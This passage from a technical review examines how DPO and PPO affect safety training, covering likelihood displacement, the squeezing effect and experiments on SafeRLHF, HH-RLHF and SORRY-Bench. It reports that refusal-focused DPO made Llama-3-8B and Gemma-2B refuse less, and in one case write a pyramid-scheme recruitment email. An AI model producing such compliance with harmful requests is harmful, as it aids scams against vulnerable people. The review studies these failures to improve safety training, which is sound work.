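Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, prove that every solution PPO can reach also minimizes the DPO loss, but that PPO cannot reach every solution that minimizes it. In their counterexample, the reference model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each and a third zero, and the first answer is labeled as preferred to the second. A model that gives the first answer 0.1, the second zero and the third 0.9 minimizes the DPO loss. PPO cannot reach that model because the KL penalty for using an answer with zero reference probability is infinite. Real language models give every text some probability, so in practice the penalty discourages such shifts but doesn't prevent them.

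Xu and colleagues then trained Llama-2-7B on SafeRLHF, in which each answer has a safety label. They preferred the more helpful answer when both were safe and the safer one otherwise. A separate model judged the outputs. The table gives the share it judged safe and a helpfulness score relative to Beaver, a released model.

| Training | Safe outputs | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on general instructions (Alpaca) | 41.6% | −2.62 |
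| DPO from that model | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after further SFT on safe answers | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8% | +2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe answers | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, first round | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| Iterative DPO, fourth round | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO from the Alpaca model | 99.5% | +1.69 |

These figures are rates of behaviour, not likelihoods of particular responses. One minus the safe share estimates the total probability of a harmful response, averaged over prompts. It was about 45% after plain DPO and 0.5% after PPO. Yan and colleagues do not report this total, and Xu and colleagues do not report how far the likelihood of the rejected responses fell, so neither study connects the two.

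Much of DPO's deficit came from the data. Removing pairs in which both answers were unsafe raised the safe share by 9 points, and iterative DPO raised it further. In each round, the current model wrote new answers, a reward model labeled them, and training restarted from the latest model. If one round moves probability from a harmful answer in the data to one that isn't, the next round can sample the new answer and reject it. Iteration also added more training and a new source of labels, so on-policy sampling may not explain the whole gain. The result held for the older Llama-1-7B, where the safe share reached 100% with iterative DPO and 98.6% with PPO. PPO's clear advantage over iterative DPO was in helpfulness.

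### On-policy pairs in safety training

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, ran a safety counterpart to the Baichuan2 comparison, measuring attack success instead of log-likelihoods. They trained six models with SFT that included safety data, then with three epochs of DPO on pairs built from the same 10,000 SafeRLHF prompts. GPT-4o scored 100 answers from each model to harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set. The table shows the percentage of answers that GPT-4o gave the worst harmfulness score.

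| Model | Both answers from the model | GPT-4o chosen, model's own rejected | Data set's chosen, model's own rejected | Data set's original pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 10 | 53 | 51 | 22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | 56 | 64 | 27 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 1 | 30 | 31 | 4 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 3 | 52 | 56 | 25 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 27 | 66 | 69 | 35 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 29 | 66 | 68 | 41 |

With only 100 answers per cell, a difference of 8 points could be due to chance, but fully on-policy pairs did best in all six models. Wang and colleagues also found that the DPO loss dropped almost to zero within a few steps when GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses. The loss formula implies a large margin when the loss is that low, yet these models were among the least safe. A simple classifier could tell GPT-4o's answers from the model's own almost perfectly, which suggests that training rewarded style. Matching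 the answers' length and relevance and removing stray formatting did not fix the problem.

The last two columns use the same chosen responses, so the difference between them must come from the rejected ones. In the mixed pairs, the model's own answer is the rejected one, whatever it contains. The models had already been through safety SFT, so some of those answers were probably refusals, in which case DPO would have made refusing less likely.

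Pan and colleagues give another reason why such pairs may teach a model little about what to avoid. If the rejected responses are fresh, unselected samples from the model being trained, the updates from them nearly cancel on average when β is small. Training is then close to SFT on the chosen responses, with a mild pull towards the reference model. On general tasks, this form of DPO and plain SFT gave almost identical scores. The updates do not cancel in this way when a judge selects the worst samples, because those are no longer typical of the model.

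Some safety recipes do make that selection. For example, *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* pairs the best answer with the worst, and discards any pair in which one answer is more than 1.5 times as long as the other. Li and colleagues get their model-written refusals by instructing the model to refuse. Without that instruction, the refusals may be much less probable, so these pairs could behave more like those with an off-policy chosen response.

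## Dialogue models: what happens to paraphrases and unseen answers

Yan and colleagues tracked only the two answers in each pair, so their results don't show how far a drop in likelihood spreads to other texts. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, tracked a much wider set of texts through SFT and DPO, including paraphrases that never appeared in training. Under DPO, the likelihood of rejected answers fell fastest, but it also fell for their paraphrases and for almost everything else, even scrambled words. Ren's doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), develops the same analysis.

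### Fourteen kinds of text

Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned small open models, Pythia (410 million to 2.8 billion parameters) and Qwen1.5 (0.5 and 1.8 billion). Each run used 5,000 random examples from Anthropic's HH-RLHF or from UltraFeedback. SFT used only the chosen answers. For 500 of the training prompts, they collected 14 kinds of text and computed the average log-likelihood of each kind at regular intervals during training.

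Besides the chosen and rejected answers, the collection included the model's own answer before fine-tuning, chosen answers to other prompts, random English sentences and scrambled words. ChatGPT also reworded each chosen and rejected answer twice, once with instructions to keep the meaning but change the words, and once with instructions to keep the format but change the meaning. It did not always follow the second instruction. In a published example, the rejected answer offers more help if the user describes the situation, and the version that was supposed to change the meaning makes the same offer. This report therefore treats both rewordings as rough paraphrases.

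That example comes from a conversation about cigarette smell. Ren and Sutherland describe the rejected answers as less preferred but still reasonable, and Kumar and colleagues found that most rejected answers in the single-turn part of HH-RLHF are safe. The curves therefore show how a fall in likelihood spreads from one text to another, but they do not measure the likelihood of harmful text.

| Text | During SFT | During DPO |
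|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer | Rises throughout | Rises briefly, then falls more slowly than its paraphrases |
| Paraphrases of the chosen answer | Rise slightly, then fall | Fall |
| Rejected answer | Rises slightly, then falls | Falls faster than its paraphrases |
| Paraphrases of the rejected answer | Fall at about the same pace as the model's original answer | Fall faster than paraphrases of the chosen answer |
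| Chosen answers to other training prompts | Rise throughout, but more slowly | Fall |
| Random English sentences | Rise slightly, then fall | Fall |
| Scrambled words | Fall throughout | Fall |

### SFT can make rejected answers more likely

During SFT, the average log-likelihood of the chosen answers rose from about −130 to −90 nats. The average for the rejected answers rose slightly at first, although the model never trained on them, and then declined.

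Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, found a more persistent rise on the same data set. They trained OPT-350M, a small model from Meta, on the chosen answers in HH-RLHF and recorded the likelihood of the rejected answers batch by batch. The likelihoods of the chosen and rejected answers rose together, and some rejected answers ended up more likely than the chosen ones. Hong and colleagues point out that the SFT loss rewards the chosen tokens without directly penalizing the rejected ones, so a model that learns to write dialogue gets better at predicting both. The later decline in Ren and Sutherland's experiment may have occurred because they trained on the same 5,000 examples for several epochs.

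A drop measured from the SFT model leaves out any rise during SFT. Suppose SFT raises the log-likelihood of a harmful answer by 5 nats and DPO then lowers it by 5. The DPO training log would show a 5-nat drop, but the answer would be as likely as it was in the pretrained model.

Chosen answers to other training prompts also became more likely throughout SFT. Ren uses this to explain a kind of hallucination where a model answers one question with material from another. By the same mechanism, SFT on refusals should make refusals more likely for other prompts, including harmless ones.

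### How one update reaches another answer

Ren and Sutherland explain these curves by working out what a single training step on one text does to the likelihood of another. For small steps, the change in the second text's token log-probabilities is approximately:

−η × A × K × G

Here η is the learning rate, and the other three terms are matrices or vectors:

- G is the gap between the model's current prediction and the training target. It sets the direction and strength of the push, and it shrinks as the model learns the target.
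- K measures how similarly the two texts depend on the network's parameters. If K is large, a push on one text also moves the other.
- A converts changes in the tokens' raw scores into changes in log-probability. It accounts for the fact that probabilities must sum to one, so raising one token lowers others.

A simple image classifier illustrates the effect of K. Training it on a handwritten 4 also makes it more likely to read a 9 as a 4, because the two digits look alike. Similarly, an SFT step on a chosen answer raises the probability of other fluent English replies. Once the model predicts the chosen answer well, G shrinks and this effect weakens. The constraint that probabilities sum to one then outweighs it, and the other replies become less likely. Scrambled words have too little in common with the chosen answer to benefit much, so their probability falls from the start.

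A DPO step contains two pushes:

−η × A × (K⁺G⁺ − K⁻G⁻)

The plus terms come from the chosen answer and the minus terms from the rejected one. Both gaps are multiplied by DPO's usual weight, β × σ(−margin). A paraphrase of the rejected answer has a large K⁻, so its likelihood falls along with the rejected answer's. It is also somewhat similar to the chosen answer, which partly offsets the fall.

K measures more than meaning. In the SFT experiments, training on one ChatGPT-written text strongly affected other ChatGPT-written texts, however different their meanings were. This complicates the paraphrase test, because ChatGPT wrote the paraphrases but not the original answers. The likelihood of the paraphrases may fall more slowly than that of the rejected answer partly because both the author and the wording changed.

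The analysis also assumes that the relative influence of one text on others stays fairly stable during training. Computing K for a language model takes too much compute, so Ren and Sutherland checked the assumption with a lower bound, which stayed fairly stable in both SFT and DPO.

### How far paraphrases fell under DPO

Ren and Sutherland plotted the DPO results but didn't tabulate them, so the numbers here are estimates from the plots. In their main experiment, the log-likelihood of the rejected answer fell by roughly 120 nats over eight epochs, from about −120 to about −240. All the paraphrases stayed between about −120 and −220, so none can have fallen by much more than 100 nats. The size of the drop varied widely between models. After six epochs on HH-RLHF, the rejected answer had fallen by about 200 nats in Qwen1.5-0.5B, but by no more than about 70 in Pythia-410M.

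The likelihood of the rejected answer fell faster than that of its paraphrases, which fell faster than that of the chosen answer's paraphrases. This order was the same across the models, so it is firmer evidence than the size of the drops. DPO did not train on any of the paraphrases, so the difference between the two sets shows that some of the preference generalized to new wording.

But the likelihoods of texts unrelated to the pair also fell. In one run with ten epochs of SFT followed by DPO, some of these texts, which included answers to other prompts and random sentences, fell from above −200 nats to near −350. Most of that fall came after DPO began, even though both stages used the same learning rate. A drop of 100 nats in the likelihood of a paraphrase of a rejected answer is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned to avoid it, since the likelihood of an unrelated sentence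 can fall by a similar amount.

These prompts all came from the training set. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports a similar result for test prompts. After DPO, the average log-likelihood fell for rejected answers that the model had never seen, but also for the chosen answers, which people had preferred.

### The squeezing effect

If every tracked text becomes less likely, the lost probability must go to other text. Ren and Sutherland propose that it moves to the token that was already most likely at each step, which they call the squeezing effect. They prove this for a single prediction in a simplified model, where training changes only the final layer, which turns the network's internal features into token scores.

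Softmax converts those scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. In the simplified model, one step that pushes down a token raises each token's score by the step size times that token's own probability, so likely tokens gain the most. The same step also lowers the pushed token's score by the full step size.

Suppose a model is about to write the first word of its answer to a dangerous request. "Sure" has a probability of 0.70, "Sorry" 0.20, "I" 0.09 and "First" 0.01. The rejected answer is a set of instructions that begins with "First". With a step size of 1, pushing down "First" works as follows:

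1. The scores of "Sure", "Sorry" and "I" rise by 0.70, 0.20 and 0.09. The score of "First" changes by 0.01 − 1, or −0.99.
2. Raising e to each change and multiplying by the old probability gives 1.410, 0.244, 0.098 and 0.004.
3. These add up to 1.756, and dividing by that total gives the new probabilities.

The table shows the result alongside two other updates of the same size.

| First word | Before | Push down "First" | Push down "Sure" | Push down "First" and raise "Sorry" |
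|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.700 | 0.803 | 0.595 | 0.523 |
| "Sorry" | 0.200 | 0.139 | 0.280 | 0.407 |
| "I" | 0.090 | 0.056 | 0.113 | 0.067 |
| "First" | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.012 | 0.003 |

Lowering the probability of "First" alone makes "Sure" more likely and "Sorry" less likely. "First" had little probability to lose, so more than nine-tenths of the gain for "Sure" comes from "Sorry" and "I". If "Sorry" had been the most likely word, the same update would have strengthened the refusal. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic when they are much worse. Squeezing can produce either, depending on which responses the model already made likely.

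Lowering the probability of "Sure", the most likely word, spreads the lost probability over all the other words. Ren and Sutherland use this to explain why on-policy pairs, whose tokens already have high probability under the model, do less damage.

In the simplified model, the pushed token always loses probability, and the most likely of the remaining tokens always gains. The effect on the other tokens depends on the distribution. In a simulation with 50 classes, Ren and Sutherland found that the lost probability spread evenly over the other classes when the distribution was nearly flat. When the distribution had a few strong peaks and they pushed down a class with a probability of about 10⁻⁵, the top class gained sharply and all the others fell, including the next most likely classes.

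The last column of the table shows an important limit on squeezing. DPO raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and at the first word both answers follow exactly the same text. The changes proportional to each token's probability therefore cancel, leaving only a rise for "Sorry" and a fall for "First". Ren and Sutherland acknowledge this cancellation but argue that squeezing dominates once the contexts differ. After the opening words of the rejected answer, DPO lowers the probability of the next token in that answer without directly raising an alternative. The most likely alternative is probably another way to continue the same harmful text.

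### Tests of the explanation

To see where the lost probability went, Ren and Sutherland fed the chosen answer to the model one token at a time. At each position they recorded the log-probability of the most likely next token, whether or not the chosen answer used it. The sum of these values rose from −113 to −63 nats over eight epochs of DPO, while the log-probabilities of the tracked texts fell. SFT had raised the log-probability of the chosen answers by less than this.

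This is good evidence that the model's predictions became more concentrated. It does not show that any particular answer gained 50 nats, because the most likely tokens at successive positions may not form a coherent text, and each is predicted from the chosen answer's preceding words instead of the model's own. Ren and Sutherland suggest that such concentration could explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after DPO.

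Squeezing should get stronger with longer SFT, because more training on chosen answers concentrates the model's predictions and leaves rejected answers less likely at the start of DPO. The likelihoods of the tracked texts did fall faster during DPO after ten epochs of SFT than after one.

Ren and Sutherland also tried to weaken the effect. They trained Qwen1.5-1.8B on both the chosen and the rejected answers during SFT, so that the rejected ones were no longer improbable when DPO began. The likelihood of the other texts then fell more slowly, and the sum for the most likely tokens ended lower than with the usual recipe. After four epochs of DPO, GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred this model's answers to the usual model's 69% of the time, and Claude 3 Haiku did so 60% of the time. Before DPO, both judges had slightly preferred the usual model. On safety pairs, however, this recipe would first train the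 model to write harmful answers and then rely on DPO to undo that training.

Squeezing explains the Baichuan2 results less well. It should be worst when the rejected answers are off-policy, but in the Baichuan2 runs the likelihood of the chosen answers fell only when both answers were on-policy. Training length may explain some of the conflict, since those runs lasted one epoch and Ren and Sutherland also saw the likelihood of chosen answers rise before it fell. Yan and colleagues attribute such falls to shared wording, which could matter here too.

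Later papers accept the squeezing effect but attribute it to different details of training. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take images and text, links it to "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model already separates easily from the chosen ones. DPO's weighting should shrink the updates from such pairs, but the paper argues that it often does not shrink them enough. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes squeezing to errors that grow rapidly in the directions where the loss curves most steeply. It proposes a training method that favours regions where the loss is flatter.

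The analysis does not apply directly to RLHF. Ren and Sutherland note that their framework assumes fixed training texts, and that PPO's loss avoids large downward pushes on tokens that are already improbable. Ren extends the framework to a newer reinforcement learning method, but the experiments are on mathematics.

### Pushing down texts without a chosen answer

Machine unlearning is a cleaner test of what happens when training lowers likelihood, because many of its methods train only on texts that the model should forget. The simplest is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training and lowers the texts' log-likelihood directly. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, tested it on TOFU, a benchmark of biographies of 200 fictitious authors. They found that the model's performance on other tasks quickly dropped to zero and its answers became gibberish.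 Rafailov and colleagues had seen a similar failure on summarization and dialogue with a method that raised the likelihood of chosen answers and lowered that of rejected ones without DPO's weighting. It produced mostly meaningless text, which they attributed to lowering likelihood without any constraint.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) keeps the rejected half of the DPO loss and drops the chosen half. With Δ again standing for the change in a text's log-likelihood from the reference model, the loss is:

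−(2/β) × log σ(−β × Δ)

The gradient of NPO equals that of gradient ascent multiplied by 2σ(β × Δ). This weight starts at 1. At β = 0.1, it drops to 0.54 once the text's log-probability has fallen by 10 nats and to 0.09 after 30 nats, while gradient ascent keeps a weight of 1 throughout. The NPO loss still has no stopping point above zero probability, but Zhang and colleagues prove that it moves the model towards collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent does. Combined with ordinary training on the texts to be kept, NPO achieved reasonable results when the model had to forget half of the TOFU data, while earlier methods struggled with a tenth.

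TOFU also compares the unlearned model with one retrained from scratch without the biographies, which is a more meaningful target than the lowest possible likelihood. Under gradient ascent, the match with the retrained model improved briefly and then got worse. A model not trained on a text still assigns it some probability, so pushing the likelihood below that level does not make the unlearned model more like the retrained one.

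NPO names no replacement answer, so by itself it is a form of suppression.

### What a test on harmful answers would need

None of these experiments measured how much training on safety pairs lowers the likelihood of differently worded harmful answers. Ren and Sutherland used general dialogue data without separating out harmful answers, as did Hong and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues tested NPO on invented biographies. The mechanism gives some reason to expect that harmful paraphrases would also become less likely, especially those that resemble the rejected answer in style and wording. There is less reason to expect a large drop for harmful answers with a different style or approach.

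A direct test would compare how much the log-likelihood falls for harmful paraphrases and for harmless texts of similar length and style, given the same prompts. If a rejected harmful answer fell by 60 nats, its paraphrases by 40 and unrelated harmless texts by 35, only about 5 nats of the paraphrases' fall would be specific to harmful content. The test should also track refusals, because if they fell by 40 nats too, the odds of the model refusing rather than writing one of the paraphrases would not have changed. Estimating the total probability of a harmful answer would also require sampling answers from the model.

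## Llama 3 and Gemma: refusal training that reduced refusals

Ren and Sutherland trained on general dialogue, whereas Razin and colleagues used DPO only on requests that a model should refuse. They trained two chat models that already refused most such requests, aiming only to make them refuse more. Instead, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. In over 70% of the training pairs, both answers were refusals. Razin and colleagues argue that when DPO trains a model to prefer one of two similar answers, both can become less likely, and answers with the opposite meaning can become more likely.

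### Earlier sightings and explanations

Razin and colleagues coined the term "likelihood displacement", but they cite six papers from 2024 that had already observed the effect. Those papers proposed different causes. Tajwar and colleagues suggested that the models had too little capacity or trained on too many pairs at once. Pal and colleagues blamed pairs whose answers differ by only a few tokens. A later paper by Rafailov and colleagues pointed to the SFT stage before DPO.

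Several of these groups had also found that DPO lowered scores on mathematics and reasoning benchmarks. Displacement is almost certain to lower these scores, because a mathematics problem has few correct answers. It was less obvious that displacement would matter for safety, since there are many acceptable ways to refuse an unsafe request.

### One prompt and one-word answers

Razin and colleagues looked for displacement in the simplest setting they could build, to find out which of the proposed causes were necessary. They took 1,000 prompts from Persona, a collection of statements that a model can agree or disagree with. The prompts were about whether the end justifies the means. One example is the statement that bad acts are sometimes necessary to achieve important goals.

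Razin and colleagues first trained each model with one epoch of SFT to answer in a single word. The answer was "No", "Never", "Maybe" or "Perhaps" for statements in favour of the objectionable view, and a word of agreement such as "Yes" or "Sure" for the others. They then ran DPO for 100 steps on one prompt, with one chosen word, one rejected word and β = 0.1. They repeated this for ten prompts per word pair and kept only the runs in which the loss fell at every step.

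| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen word | Words of different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.96 → 0.27 | None |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.77 | None |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | None |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

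An 8-billion-parameter model has ample capacity for one pair of words, so displacement doesn't require limited capacity or a large data set. It also occurred in models that skipped SFT, including Llama-3-8B, where the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.94 to 0.10.

The table gives the largest fall between any two training steps, not the change from start to finish. The step-by-step results are less alarming. In OLMo-1B, "Yes" gained 0.40 within five steps of training towards "No", in all eight runs that Razin and colleagues kept. But by step 25, the token that had gained the most was "no" with a space in front, which the model treats as separate from "No". By step 100, two such spellings of "no" had together gained 0.84. In Gemma-2B, "No" itself had gained 0.84 by step 100. "Yeah" had been among the top three gainers at step 5 in only one run out of ten.

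The move to the opposite answer was therefore real but brief. The largest falls in the table can also be harmless. When "Yes" dropped to 0.03 in Llama-3-8B, the lost probability went to other spellings of "yes".

### Why the opposite word can gain

The explanation depends on how a language model scores possible next tokens. The network turns the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden embedding. For each token in the vocabulary, the last layer holds another list of the same length, called the token's unembedding. To get a token's score, the model takes the inner product of the two lists, which means it multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results.

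When the chosen and rejected answers are each one word, DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen word's unembedding minus the rejected word's. The subtraction cancels whatever the two words have in common. "No" and "Never" both express disagreement, so little of that meaning remains in the difference, and the training step mostly follows the ways the two words differ. Any other token whose unembedding points in that direction becomes more likely.

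An invented example with two-number embeddings shows the effect. The first number stands for disagreement and the second for plainness of style.

| Word | Disagreement | Plainness | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" (chosen) | 1 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| "Never" (rejected) | 1 | −1 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| "Yes" | −1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.53 |

Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (0, 1.2), which has no disagreement component. Adding twice this difference to the hidden embedding raises the score of "No" by 0.48, lowers that of "Never" by 2.4 and raises that of "Yes" by 2.4. The lead of "No" over "Never" has grown, which lowers the loss, but "Yes" is now the most likely answer.

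Razin and colleagues measured the same imbalance in real embeddings, which have thousands of entries. They split each difference into a part along the chosen word's unembedding and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part was longer for every model and word pair in the table. For "No" over "Never" in Gemma-2B, its length was 3.14, compared with 0.16 for the other part.

Their first theorem shows that, at any moment in training on one such pair, the chosen word's log-likelihood falls faster when its unembedding overlaps more with the rejected word's. It also falls faster when the unembeddings of other likely words overlap more with the difference between the two, the chosen word's unembedding minus the rejected word's. A second theorem shows that the overlap with this difference also determines which of the other words gain most.

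Both results depend on the hidden embedding changing. Razin and colleagues prove that the chosen word never becomes less likely if the embedding stays fixed and only the last layer trains, as in Ren and Sutherland's simplified model. The squeezing effect therefore cannot by itself explain displacement in one-word answers.

### The CHES score

Whole answers add a second source of displacement, because the network computes a hidden embedding at every position in an answer. A training step on one answer affects another to the extent that their hidden embeddings overlap, which is part of what K measures in Ren and Sutherland's analysis. For a single pair, Razin and colleagues prove that the chosen answer's log-likelihood falls faster as this quantity grows:

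(weighted overlaps between chosen and rejected embeddings) − (weighted overlaps among the chosen answer's own embeddings)

The weights lie between −2 and 2 and depend on the model's next-token predictions at the two positions. On average, over 69% of them were positive in the models and data sets that Razin and colleagues checked. They therefore set every weight to one, which gives the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If S⁺ is the sum of the chosen answer's hidden embeddings and S⁻ the sum of the rejected answer's, then:

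CHES = S⁺ · S⁻ − S⁺ · S⁺

A higher score means the model represents the two answers more similarly, and it should predict more displacement. Computing the score takes one pass over the data and no training. The same pair can score differently in different models.

The theorems rest on strong simplifications. They treat each hidden embedding as a parameter that training can set directly, although in a real network all the embeddings come from shared weights. They assume infinitely small training steps and describe the rate of change at one moment, not the total change over a run. The theorem for whole answers covers only one training pair, whose answers begin with different tokens. Setting the weights to one is another approximation, since nearly a third of them were not positive. The theorems motivate the score, but whether to use it depends on how well it predicts displacement in practice.

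Razin and colleagues tested that on two sets of general preference data, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm. They ranked the pairs by CHES score, took groups of 512 from five points in the ranking, and ran DPO on each group separately. The higher a group's score, the further the likelihood of its chosen answers fell, without exception. In the lowest-scoring groups, the chosen answers became more likely. Two simpler measures, the number of edits that turn one answer into the other and the overlap between the two answers' last hidden embeddings, did not show this pattern.

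Length explains some of this success. Suppose both answers have the same average hidden embedding M, and their lengths are n⁺ and n⁻ tokens. The score is then:

n⁺ × (n⁻ − n⁺) × (M · M)

This is positive whenever the rejected answer is longer. One of the highest-scoring pairs for Gemma-2B is two hair-braiding tutorials, where the chosen one has 268 tokens and the rejected one has 564. One of the lowest-scoring pairs for Llama-3-8B is a 508-token recipe and a 16-token stub. Razin and colleagues noticed this pattern but did not test length alone as a predictor. For the safety experiment, they used a normalized score, which replaces the sums S⁺ and S⁻ with averages.

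### Training two chat models to refuse

SORRY-Bench is a test set of unsafe requests. Razin and colleagues used 435 of its prompts and set aside 15% of them for testing, which leaves about 370 for training. The procedure was a common one for on-policy preference data:

1. The chat model wrote two answers to each prompt.
2. A judge model labeled each answer as a refusal or not, and a refusal always beat a non-refusal.
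3. When both answers were of the same type, a reward model called PairRM picked the chosen one.
4. The chat model trained on the pairs for one epoch of DPO at β = 0.1.

In one pair where both answers are refusals, the prompt asks for an email that recruits retired women into a pyramid scheme. Llama's chosen answer declines to write the email, its rejected answer refuses to help with a pyramid scheme, and both end with the same offer of other help. After DPO, the model wrote the email.

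The refusal rates quoted at the start are for the training prompts, and refusal rates fell by similar amounts on the held-out prompts. If all non-refusals are counted as harmful, the total probability of harmful answers, averaged over prompts, rose from 25.6% to 66.6% for Llama and from 19.5% to 45.2% for Gemma. These figures are upper estimates because a non-refusal can be harmless or useless.

Llama's chosen answers lost 48.1 nats on average, which makes a text about 8 × 10²⁰ times less likely. The overall probability of a refusal fell by only 0.8 nats. Most of that probability must have remained on refusals worded differently, since the model still refused a third of the time. The drop in the chosen answers' likelihood therefore greatly overstates the change in behaviour, even in this case, where displacement did real harm.

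Razin and colleagues do not report log-likelihoods for the rejected answers, but the loss gives a lower bound on how far they fell. The loss starts at log 2 for every pair, and they used a learning rate at which it ended lower. An average loss below log 2 requires a positive average margin, so the rejected answers must have fallen by more than the chosen ones on average, or more than 48.1 nats for Llama and 59.2 for Gemma. Most of those rejected answers were refusals, so a training log would have shown a steep drop in rejected likelihood while the model became less safe.

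### Other possible causes of the drop in refusals

Razin and colleagues got similar results when they chose between answers of the same type at random. The drop in refusals therefore did not happen because the reward model, PairRM, ranked the weaker of two refusals higher, for instance the more accommodating one.

Random labels may also do damage because refusals are formulaic, so a stock phrase chosen for one prompt can easily be rejected for another. Razin and colleagues prove that, for one-word answers, such contradictions further lower the likelihood of the chosen answer. They also show that other pairs can lower it without contradicting it. The proof does not cover whole sentences, but contradictory labels on near-identical refusals seem likely to have a similar effect.

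Razin and colleagues also trained each model separately on the pairs of two refusals and on the pairs of two non-refusals, and refusal rates dropped in both cases. By analogy with "No" and "Never", training a model to prefer one refusal over another can move probability to compliant answers. The same analogy suggests that training it to prefer one compliant answer over another could move probability to refusals, yet the models refused less. The theorems allow this because they do not predict which whole answers gain probability, but the analogy alone does not explain it.

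Alternatively, refusal behaviour may be fragile, so that many kinds of further training weaken it. Razin and colleagues cite several studies in which SFT on seemingly harmless data made chat models less safe. Their training was also fairly aggressive. They tried five learning rates and used the largest stable one, 5 × 10⁻⁶, which is 50 times the rate in their one-word experiments. With about 370 pairs in batches of 32, the whole epoch took only 12 updates. Because the rise of "Yes" in the one-word runs was brief, refusals might have recovered with longer training, but Razin and colleagues did not report longer runs. General fragility can't fully explain the drop, however, because changing the data or the loss prevented it.

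### Three remedies

Razin and colleagues tested three changes to the training. The first added an SFT term to the loss to directly reward a higher likelihood for the chosen answer. The second replaced the model's own answers with human-labelled answers from SORRY-Bench, written by a range of models. In each of these pairs, one answer was a refusal and the other was not. The third used only the 5% of the original pairs with the lowest normalized CHES scores. The table gives the average change in the chosen answers' log-likelihood over three runs, in nats.

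| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |
| DPO on filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the SFT term |

Filtering raised refusal rates more than the SFT term did, even though the log-probability of the chosen answers still fell steeply. For Gemma, it fell by 45.7 nats with filtering and 59.2 without, yet refusals became more common with filtering and less common without it. Llama's figure for plain DPO is less certain, with a standard deviation of 22.1 nats across runs. In the filtered runs, the lost probability evidently went to other refusals, which did no harm. The size of the drop is therefore a poor guide to whether a model has become less safe.

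IPO gave the same pattern. Plain IPO lowered the log-likelihood of the chosen answers by 73.4 nats in Gemma and 65.9 in Llama, and with filtering it still fell by 45.9 and 29.2. IPO's bounded target did not help much, because Razin and colleagues used a setting that puts the target gap at 50 nats.

Pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals tended to have higher CHES scores than pairs with one of each. The filter therefore favoured pairs that teach the model to refuse. A developer could select such pairs from the judge's labels alone, but Razin and colleagues did not compare their score with that simpler rule.

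The filtered set also had only about 18 pairs (5% of 370), which is less than one batch, so the run was much shorter than the others in addition to using cleaner data. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs, or about 55, worked equally well, but refusals dropped again when more were kept. A run on 18 random pairs would show how much of the benefit came from training less. Less training could explain why refusals did not fall, but not why they rose.

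### Pairs with one refusal and one harmful answer

The human-labelled data are the closest to the standard safety pair, and DPO worked as intended on them. Those runs also used a learning rate five times lower than the original runs and answers from other models, and both differences could have contributed. But the filtered runs also avoided the drop in refusals while keeping the higher learning rate and the model's own answers, so the contrast within each pair is the most likely common cause.

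Neither result measures how much less likely harmful answers became. On the human-labelled pairs, the log-likelihood of Llama's chosen answers rose by 24.9 nats. A positive average margin then implies only that the log-likelihood of the rejected answers rose by less than that, so they could have become more likely too.

Xu and colleagues' results on SafeRLHF support the emphasis on contrast, because DPO made outputs much safer after they removed pairs that lacked contrast. They selected pairs using safety labels, not CHES scores.

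Their iterative runs, however, suggest that training on pairs of two safe answers doesn't always do harm. About 87% of outputs were already safe after the first round, and the share rose to almost 100% by the fourth. If the second round had used two unselected answers per prompt, at least three-quarters of its pairs would have held two safe answers. A safe answer need not be a refusal, and the answers in these pairs may have differed more from each other than Llama's stock refusals did. Razin and colleagues do not claim that harmful displacement always occurs, and they note that developers have used DPO successfully in many models.

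The risk still matters for ordinary safety data, where Kumar and colleagues found few pairs with a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one. Developers who run several rounds of training also create more pairs in which both answers are refusals as their model improves.

*Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics Beyond Likelihood Displacement* (2026) reports that many margin-based losses lower the likelihood of the chosen answer along with the rejected one, and that no general mechanism yet prevents this. In *MCP Safety Training* (2025), DPO on refusals increased refusals in the best model. The training used 4,410 pairs to teach models to refuse attacks that arrive through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools. Before training, no model scored above 25% on the strictest measure of refusal. Afterwards the best one, Llama-3.1-8B, reached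 about a third.

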